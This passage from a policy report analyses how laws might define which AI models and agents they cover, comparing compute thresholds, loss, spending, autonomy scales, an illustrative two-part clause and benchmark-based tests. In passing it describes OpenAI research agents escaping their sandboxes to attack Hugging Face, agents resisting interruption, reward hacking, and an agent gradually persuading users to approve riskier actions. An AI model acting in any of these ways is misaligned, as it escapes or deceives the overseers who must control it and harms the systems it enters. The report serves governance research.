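| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
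| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| 1.3 times | 7.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 | Almost 9 years |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when California enacted SB 53 fifteen months ago needs about 10^25 now. Anthropic's proposed threshold would therefore roughly restore the law's original coverage, but it would be out of date by early 2028.

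The lowest rate comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the invention and tuning of the transformer design, have probably amounted to less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. The essay counts other advances separately, such as methods for handling long texts, and attributes much of the fall in running costs to distillation. This is a serious disagreement about where progress comes from, but it matters less for the threshold, because a regulator cares how much compute a dangerous capability takes, whether the saving came from a better algorithm or better data.

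The sixfold figure is an average over many skills. The compute needed for a skill that matters for safety, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could fall faster or slower than that. A company also has to know the better methods to use them.

The argument about numbers stems from a disagreement about what the threshold is for. If a law is meant to cover the leading group of models, its threshold has to rise as developers train those models with more compute, or it will also cover models that have fallen behind. A threshold meant to catch any model that can do a particular dangerous thing has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. No single figure can serve both purposes for long. Sacks assumes the law is meant for the leading group and therefore finds 10^25 much too low, while McCandlish is more concerned with what models can do and finds 10^26 too high.

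### Training and use that the count leaves out

Distillation is the clearest way to reproduce a capability with less compute than it first required. A developer trains a large model, the teacher, at great expense. The teacher then generates millions of worked answers, and the developer trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. These answers are cleaner and more relevant than text from the internet, so the student needs far fewer operations to become good at the same tasks.

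Suppose a teacher model has a trillion weights and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating text takes roughly 2 operations per weight per token, so producing 500 billion tokens of answers takes about 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including those answers, takes another 6 × 10^24. The recitals of the EU AI Act include synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, so the student's total under the Act is 7 × 10^24. California's statute doesn't mention it, so the total there is more likely 6 × 10^24. Neither total includes the 3 × 10^26 FLOP that gave the teacher its capabilities, so the student is below every threshold in force.

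Developers can use distillation to train smaller models from their own larger ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it in-house, where it wrote training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and helped judge its outputs. Developers can also distill a rival's model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. The article attributes only part of that difference to distillation, and also lists borrowed efficiency methods, training data and environments that several laboratories use, and stolen secrets.

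Companies reuse models as well as their outputs, and can build a series of releases from a single pretraining run. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested models on dated events to see where their knowledge faded, and speculates that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards all come from the same run. Under California's rule, each release inherits the compute of the base model and adds its own later training. If the base took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a release with another 2 × 10^25 totals 9 × 10^25 and falls outside the law. A second release that starts again from the base and adds 4 × 10^25 totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. If the developer had built the second release on top of the first, the total would have been 1.3 × 10^26. A model's legal status can therefore depend on which earlier models it was built from, and only the developer knows that.

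The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out that figure, it may instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk.

The guidelines use compute to decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new responsible party. For Alder, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $28 million of chip time. This protects ordinary business customers, who spend far less, from becoming the responsible party. But the most worrying changes are often cheap too. A company could remove a model's refusals, or train it to use hacking tools, for a tiny fraction of that sum.

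None of these counts include the computation used when a model runs. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, try a problem many times, or work alongside copies of itself. If one attempt at breaking into a system has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Real attempts are rarely independent, but making more of them still raises the chance of success without any change to the model's weights. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could not have been predicted from the training compute of the models involved.

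A law could count the compute used to run a model, but the developer cannot know that amount before release. It also depends on the customer's budget, which changes from day to day.

### Measuring prediction error instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different number that developers already record. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki recommends tracking pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text that the developer kept out of its training data:

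loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the correct token).

A lower loss means that a model predicts tokens better. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once its models got below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%.

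A threshold based on loss would avoid one problem with compute thresholds. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the model stays on the same side of a loss threshold. Measuring loss would also take little extra work, since developers already use it to manage training.

But it ignores everything after pretraining, and Kaplan's reply shows how much that can be. Anthropic scores models on an internal index that combines many capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The gap is wider for OpenAI's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures from Kaplan's post:

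| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much stronger. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. The comparison between the two companies is rough because they measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups.

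In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes perplexity as one of several measures but points out that the score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. That would make it hard to write a single legal threshold for all developers. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. More recently, loss and capability have diverged in the other direction. According to Radar Digital, METR found that loss at OpenAI has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but capability scores have not accelerated to match.

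### Spending, revenue and users

Another option is to regulate the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggest the law could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as a billion dollars a year. Much of the risk comes from how a company secures, tests and uses its models, and a company changes more slowly than its products.

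Anthropic's accounts support them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Birch's prices, a 10^26 training run would cost about a third of one per cent of a year's spending at the current rate. The rest pays for experiments, serving customers, and other models. A test based on company spending would easily cover Anthropic, whereas the compute test misses most of its models. The spending test would also apply to research models that never reach the market, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

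Spending tests have different flaws. A carmaker that spends two billion dollars on self-driving software would qualify, so the law would need to describe the relevant work, which again means defining a general-purpose model. Accountants would also have to separate the cost of developing models from the cost of running them, although the same chips do both. The bigger problem is that a spending test could miss small companies. If the sixfold rate holds, a capability that costs 139 million dollars of chip time today will cost about 4 million in two years, and a small company with a good teacher model might manage with less. Such a company could build something dangerous while spending far less than a billion dollars. That is a strong reason not to rely on spending alone, though at present the most capable models do come from very large spenders.

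Revenue is a worse measure of danger than training compute because it lags behind capability. These laws should use it to estimate how much regulatory burden a developer can bear.

The number of users helps measure a different part of the risk. If a model gives bad medical advice one time in a million, the harm depends mostly on how many people ask. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, and the Commission weighs this with other criteria when deciding whether to designate a model. The number of users is much less informative about the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control. OpenAI's research model had no outside users when it broke into Hugging Face. Regulators also learn the number of users only after release, and they may never learn it for a model whose weights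 anyone can download.

California has not yet settled which of these tests to rely on. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies SB 53 covers among the design decisions still open as the state implements the law. A week later, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The exact compute threshold would matter less for those standards.

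### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is most defensible as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use it to find the models that deserve a closer look, but should not base the strictest duties on it alone. Thorough testing is expensive, and there are far too many models to test them all. A compute threshold excludes nearly all of them at almost no cost, and developers of the remaining models know before training that they should expect questions from regulators.

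Kaplan's disclosure does not refute this argument. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the leading developers benefit from efficiency gains as much as anyone else. Nesov estimates that Anthropic's newest methods reduce the compute needed about threefold. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also a guess, matching it would still take about 10^26 today. The strongest models may well remain above 10^26 for some time, even as many very capable ones fall below it. backslashN is more pessimistic and worries that computing clusters too small to monitor may soon suffice to train dangerous models.

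A threshold used as a filter should be too low rather than too high, because a model it misses gets no further examination, while one it wrongly catches can be cleared later. That favours 10^25 over 10^26 for duties such as notifying a regulator and reporting basic test results. Sacks's objection is weaker when the duties are this light, since a start-up would face some paperwork and a modest testing bill. The objection regains its force if legislators attach the full set of duties to the same threshold, or if the paperwork grows.

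The EU's rebuttable presumption comes closest to this arrangement, while the enacted American laws have no second stage that could correct an error. The distilled student model, at 7 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below even the lower threshold. Only the EU could still cover it, if the Commission learned of the model and had evidence of its capabilities.

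## How could autonomous decision-making be defined in law?

A compute threshold treats a chatbot and a coding agent alike if the same model runs both. Legislators who worry about models acting on their own therefore need a separate definition of autonomy. The everyday word combines at least five properties:

- Acting without approval: nobody has to agree before the agent sends an email or deletes a file.
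- Acting for a long time: the agent keeps working for hours or days after a single instruction.
- Choosing intermediate goals: an agent told to make a website faster decides by itself to replace the database.
- Having tools and resources: the agent can use a browser, a command line, a bank account or rented computers.
- Resisting interruption: the agent carries on, or finds a way around the obstacle, when someone tries to stop it.

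An agent can have some of these properties without the others. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe one agent that runs constantly without supervision but can use only a calculator, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. They consider the calculator agent more autonomous. But it is harmless however long it runs, so a law that applied to any agent acting without approval would cover it for no good reason.

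How long an agent runs is a poor test on its own, because an operator can divide the work among many agents. A thousand agents that each run for ten minutes do about as much work as one agent running for a week, but a rule about agents that run for more than a day would cover none of them.

Resistance to interruption is the most alarming of the five, but it doesn't work as a condition for coverage. The law would start to apply only after an agent had failed to stop when told to, and the agent may have stopped every time before that. California's SB 53 treats evading control as a kind of catastrophic risk, which seems a better way to handle it.

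### Ability and permission

A model may be able to do things that the people running it don't allow. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that autonomy is partly a design decision, because a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, but its permissions depend on the system around it, and an operator can often change them by changing a setting.

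A law that defines autonomy by what a model is able to do puts the duty on the developer and covers the model even if every user supervises it closely. If the definition instead depends on what a system is permitted to do, the duty falls on whoever runs the system. The developer of a model that could do great damage unsupervised may then have no duty until someone removes the supervision.

The Hugging Face attack is a strong argument against relying on permission alone, because OpenAI's agents had no permission to leave their sandboxes.

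Relying on ability alone has a different flaw, which Feng and colleagues find in AI companies' own safety frameworks. Several of these frameworks treat a model's ability to finish a task by itself, such as earning its own revenue, as a sign of danger. An agent that can finish the task only if a user clicks "approve" once would therefore pass as safer than one that needs no approval, though the risk is much the same.

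### The AI Act's low bar

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the EU AI Act's "varying levels of autonomy" as some independence from human involvement. Even a translation tool can meet this standard. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines require only a "reasonable degree of independence of action" and exclude systems that work solely under full manual control. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* notes that a person can type in every input, as long as the system produces the output by itself.

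That suits a law that begins by covering nearly all AI and then sorts systems by their use, but it does not help identify agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that neither the Act nor its draft technical standards define "agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the European Commission takes the view that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. That would give autonomy more weight than its place in Annex XIII suggests, but the Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

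Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has warned that the Act's definition may not capture what agents do, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. The definition, reproduced in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), covers systems that generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The list omits actions. The words "such as" probably allow them to be included, but a new law could avoid the argument by naming them.

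### When does a person's approval count?

European data protection law has dealt with a similar problem since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes how lawyers worried for years about the word "solely". The word alone does not settle whether a decision is still solely automated if a clerk glances at the computer's answer and signs it.

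The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a closely related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of the method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

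The court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the score was the decision, and a computer had produced it without human help. The court also noted that SCHUFA's argument would have left the applicant with no way to get an explanation. The applicant could not have demanded one from SCHUFA, which supposedly decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

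A human step at the end of a process does not make the process human if the machine's answer nearly always determines the outcome. The judges placed the decision at an earlier point, before any bank clerk was involved, and did not rule that the clerk's approval was a sham. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. A company selling identical scores might win if lenders treated them as one factor among many.

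Legislators would need to adapt this reasoning for AI agents. A good agent mostly makes sensible requests, so frequent approval is weak evidence that the reviewer is a rubber stamp. If one request in a hundred deserves a refusal, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the next hundred does, and a careful reviewer would then approve them all. Inserting some requests that the reviewer ought to refuse, and counting how many are approved, would be more informative.

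California's rules on automated decisions cover systems that "assist or replace" human discretion and materially affect people, according to the definition quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). Because the definition avoids the word "solely", a company can't escape the rules by adding a person to the process. But if a law on autonomous agents used the same words, it would cover every tool that gives advice and fail to distinguish advising from acting.

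Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals from automated decisions about them, so it would not cover most of what worries people about frontier agents. For example, an agent that wipes a company's servers would normally fall outside it.

### Levels of driving automation

The best-known graded scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), has six levels, ranging from no automation to a car that drives itself everywhere. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver in the conditions it was designed for.

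The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles, and cites the SAE levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. The SAE levels are useful to lawyers because they specify who has to be watching and under what conditions. A car can be at level 4 on mapped city streets in good weather and have no rating in snow. An AI agent's rating could likewise apply only to particular tools and settings.

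Driving is much easier to grade than the work of a general-purpose agent, because the task is familiar and the same few dangers recur on every road. An agent might book flights and then rewrite payroll software, so nobody can list in advance all the conditions it will work under.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for these talks to 2013. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives the working definition as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention in those functions. This definition depends on what a weapon does, so it may cover a weapon that uses no AI and exclude a remotely piloted drone.

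A weapon can be autonomous even though a human activates it, because that person may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, since someone nearly always gives the original instruction. A legal definition should distinguish starting a task from approving the actions that follow.

Diplomats have found it harder to say how much human control is enough. A draft that ThePrint quoted in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That wording is probably easier to accept because it doesn't specify how much control is required. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the text, and one delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems.

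The expert group nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without settling the question. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of this year, and in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed negotiations.

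CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The talks are therefore a poor reason to delay national law. Experts from rival powers agreed on elements that describe autonomous weapons by function, and the hardest dispute in November was over legal force.

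### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designer meant it to operate without its user. They illustrate their five levels by keeping the agent's model and tools the same and giving it the same request at each level, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
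|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | They draft a plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches an action on a list that needs approval |
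| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The scale describes permission clearly, and a company could apply it without knowing anything about training compute. But the distinction that matters most to a legislator falls within level 4. A law that covered "level 4 and above" would treat an agent that needs approval for every payment, deletion and message the same as one that needs approval only at login screens.

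The word "user" would also need to change, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. A supervising agent could then approve everything, and the agent it supervises would stay at level 4 with no human involved.

Under the proposal, an outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The certificate would lapse if any of these changed, although minor updates could be renewed more quickly. This fits the way agents work, since a new database tool can matter more than a new model, but a product that changes every week could need constant renewals.

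The proposed test is less convincing. An evaluator runs the agent without a user, then gradually adds human help until the agent reaches a set success rate. Agents that need less help get a higher level. An unsupervised agent that performs badly without help could therefore get a low level, even though nobody is there to stop it from doing damage.

Graded scales also define the same level number differently, so any statute that refers to "level 3" should name the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes an earlier scale from Morris and colleagues on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

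### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels into an autonomy scale from 0 to 5 and add three more scales. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters. Goal complexity is how far it can break an aim into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. They rate four systems, among them AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving car:

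| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer. A law that used only the autonomy score would therefore treat them the same. Their efficacy scores differ, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can score very differently once someone connects it to tools.

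They score efficacy with a grid that combines the agent's power over its environment with the type of environment. An agent with complete control of a simulated world scores 3, while one with complete control of a physical environment scores 5. The grid suits software agents badly because its middle category, "mediated" environments, is for agents that affect the world only through human intermediaries. An agent that breaks into a server needs no intermediary and touches nothing physical. The grid also takes the environment as given, so OpenAI's agents would have scored no more than 3 while everyone believed their sandboxes were sealed.

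Four scales describe an agent better than one scale does, but they are harder to turn into a rule. If each has six grades, there are 6^4 = 1,296 possible profiles, and someone has to decide which of them carry duties. The scheme is more useful to drafters as a checklist, especially for remembering that a lack of approval matters only when an agent can do something of consequence.

### An illustrative clause

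The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. "Covered model" means any model above whatever threshold the rest of the law sets.

1. A covered model is *capable of autonomous action* if, given tools that a competent user could obtain, it can choose and carry out a series of consequential actions towards a goal without a human approving each one.
2. An AI system *acts autonomously* if it runs such a model and its operator lets it take consequential actions without effective human approval of each one.
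3. An action is *consequential* if it changes, or gives access to, data, software, money, computing resources or physical objects outside the system's own workspace.
4. Approval is *effective* if a human can see beforehand what the action will do and has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse. An instruction to start a task is not approval of the actions that follow.
5. It makes no difference whether anyone has supplied the model or system to others.

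Paragraph 1 concerns ability and would lead to duties for the developer, while paragraph 2 concerns permission and would lead to duties for the operator. The focus on consequential actions follows the weapons talks in defining a system by its functions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly advises providers to begin by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

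### The chatbot with approvals

An assistant might be able to send emails and pay invoices, but only after its user presses a button that shows the recipient and the amount. Paragraph 1 covers the model and paragraph 2 does not apply to the assistant, which seems right. A law that tested only ability would treat the assistant like an unsupervised agent. If the assistant bundled sixty payments behind a button marked "continue", the user's approval would no longer be effective and paragraph 2 would apply.

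A harder case is a user who approves actions without reading them. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4, and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually persuading a bored user to approve riskier actions. The clause doesn't cover it, because the test in paragraph 4 is only whether the human had a fair chance to refuse. If the test also required real attention, the product's legal status would change with each customer's habits. A workable compromise would be to follow the SCHUFA judgment and base the classification on typical use. If the provider's records show that most users approve within a second, the provider should have to treat the system as autonomous.

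### The coding agent that runs for days

Suppose a customer tells an agent to rewrite an accounting program in another language and leaves the agent to work alone for three days. If the agent edits files, installs software from the internet and updates the live service in that time, both parts of the clause apply.

Now suppose the agent works on an offline copy and an engineer reviews the result before it goes live. The only consequential action is the final update, and a human approves it, so paragraph 2 does not apply even though the agent has run for just as long. A rule based on running time would wrongly cover this case. The exemption depends on the engineer being able to review the changes properly. If the engineer has one afternoon to review 40,000 changed lines, the approval is not effective, because that is too little time for anyone to check them properly.

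Paragraph 3 is too broad because it covers an assistant that only looks up public web pages, which are data outside its workspace. Drafters could limit the clause to non-public data, but an agent that reads only public pages can still leak a secret by including it in a web address it requests. They might therefore exempt only agents whose lookups go through a search service that filters such requests.

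### The research agent inside a company

Paragraph 5 covers agents that a developer uses only internally, such as one that designs and runs training experiments on the developer's own computers. A clause limited to products on the market would miss these agents.

The EU's position is less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union, while Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system is released or put into service. On a plain reading, an agent that a company is still studying would be exempt, but one that its staff rely on every day might not be. An AI laboratory can be studying an agent that its staff already rely on, which makes it unclear whether the exemption applies.

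A developer could undo the effect of paragraph 5 by declaring its entire computing cluster to be the "workspace", because almost nothing the agent did there would then count as consequential. The definition should therefore cover only an area that the operator can show the model is unable to escape. This would burden some careful safety researchers who run dangerous tests in well-isolated systems, but asking them for that evidence is reasonable after this year's incidents.

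### The model released without tools

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights without a browser, command line or agent software, and other people add all three within days. Paragraph 1 covers the model because its test is what the model can do with tools that a competent user could obtain. A clause limited to the model as released would not cover it, since the developer could truthfully say that it only produces text. Paragraph 2 covers whoever adds the tools and lets the resulting agent act.

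Existing EU rules do not fit the second step well. Adding tools takes no training compute, so the Commission's one-third rule would not make the person who adds them the provider of a new model. Schnurr points to a related gap in the rules for systems. The Act can make a company responsible for a high-risk system if it changes the system's intended purpose, but an agent may start doing high-risk work, such as screening job applicants, even though no one chose that purpose. Paragraph 2 avoids this problem because it depends on what the operator lets the agent do.

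The clause is also too broad. It treats a hobbyist who lets an open-weight model control the lights at home as the operator of an autonomous system, so it needs an exemption for trivial risks. The phrase "tools that a competent user could obtain" will also cause disputes, because a model may fail with free agent software but succeed with software that a specialist team spent six months building.

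The table compares the clause with simpler wordings on the assumption that all four cases use the same frontier model and that the chatbot's user reads each request.

| Wording | Chatbot with approvals | Coding agent | Internal research agent | Model without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates with "varying levels of autonomy" | Covered, wrongly | Covered | Covered unless a research exemption applies | Missed until someone builds a system |
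| Acts without approval of each action | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Missed at release |
| The same, but only for products on the market | Not covered | Covered | Missed | Missed at release |
| Runs for more than a day without human input | Not covered | Covered, even if offline and reviewed | Missed if it works in short runs | Missed at release |
| Model can act without approval if given tools | Covered, wrongly | Covered | Covered | Covered |
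| Two-part clause | Model covered, system not | Both covered | Both covered | Model covered at release, system once it has tools |

The two-part clause handles these cases best, but paragraph 1 excludes very little. Almost any frontier model on sale in December 2026 can carry out a series of actions if someone gives it tools, so the paragraph would hardly narrow a category that already depends on compute. Paragraph 1 would be more useful as an alternative criterion, covering capable models that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Drafters would then have to specify which tasks a model must complete to qualify, how long those tasks are and how often it must succeed.

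## Can capability tests fix a legal threshold?

A law that covers capable models regardless of their training compute needs a test whose result both regulators and developers would accept. The EU needs one most urgently, because the AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones but gives no procedure for doing so. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

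### Combining benchmarks into one score

The method starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond: hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH level 5: the hardest problems in a large mathematics collection.
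- HumanEval: short programming exercises.
- SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 tasks): repairs to real software.
- MLE-bench (a reduced version): machine-learning engineering.

The last two require a model to work as an agent. A suitable benchmark measures general ability, is public and widely known, and costs no more than about $1,000 to run. It also needs to leave room for higher scores. Once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, the benchmark counts as saturated and the regulator should replace it.

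The regulator then has to decide how much weight to give each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination works as a rough measure of general capability.

The annex tries this on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. For each benchmark *i*, the method takes a model's result *x*, subtracts the average *m* across all models, divides by the spread *s* and multiplies by the weight *w* from the analysis:

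score = sum over the benchmarks of *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) ÷ *s*ᵢ

With the annex's data, this amounts to writing each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplying it by a fixed number (2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), adding the four products and subtracting 5.25.

The regulator turns the score into a threshold by choosing a reference model, one that it considers right on the border. The annex uses OpenAI's GPT-4o:

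2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98.

Without rounding the weights, the result is 0.993. The table shows how this line would divide some of the other models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 |
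| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.779 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

If GPT-4o is the right reference, a capability test could correct the EU's compute presumption for two of these models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model scores well above GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B scores well below GPT-4o, although its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP according to Meta, nearly four times the threshold.

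Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in tiers to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The others move on to GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with suggested minimums of 40% and 45%, and only the models that remain are given the expensive agent tests. These percentages are illustrative.

The last row of the table shows the risk of this shortcut. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 to improve its reasoning, but R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of its token allowance before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe this as a fault in their set-up. An official test with the same fault would have cleared one of the strongest models of its time at the first and cheapest step.

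Models near the threshold are also hard to separate. Mistral Large falls 0.051 short of GPT-4o's score, a gap that about three more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond would have closed. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested robustness by adding random errors to the results, and the order of the models barely changed when the errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. But independent errors of that size on all four benchmarks add up to about 0.13 in the combined score, more than twice Mistral Large's shortfall, so borderline cases can remain undecided even when the overall ranking is very stable.

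The study calls the annex a proof of concept with many known failures, and leaves open whether the method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. The meaning of the combined score is not fully clear, and the score depends on which models and benchmarks are in the table. The four weights are almost equal, so a plain average would give nearly the same ranking and would be much easier to explain to a court.

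### How far models have outgrown the example

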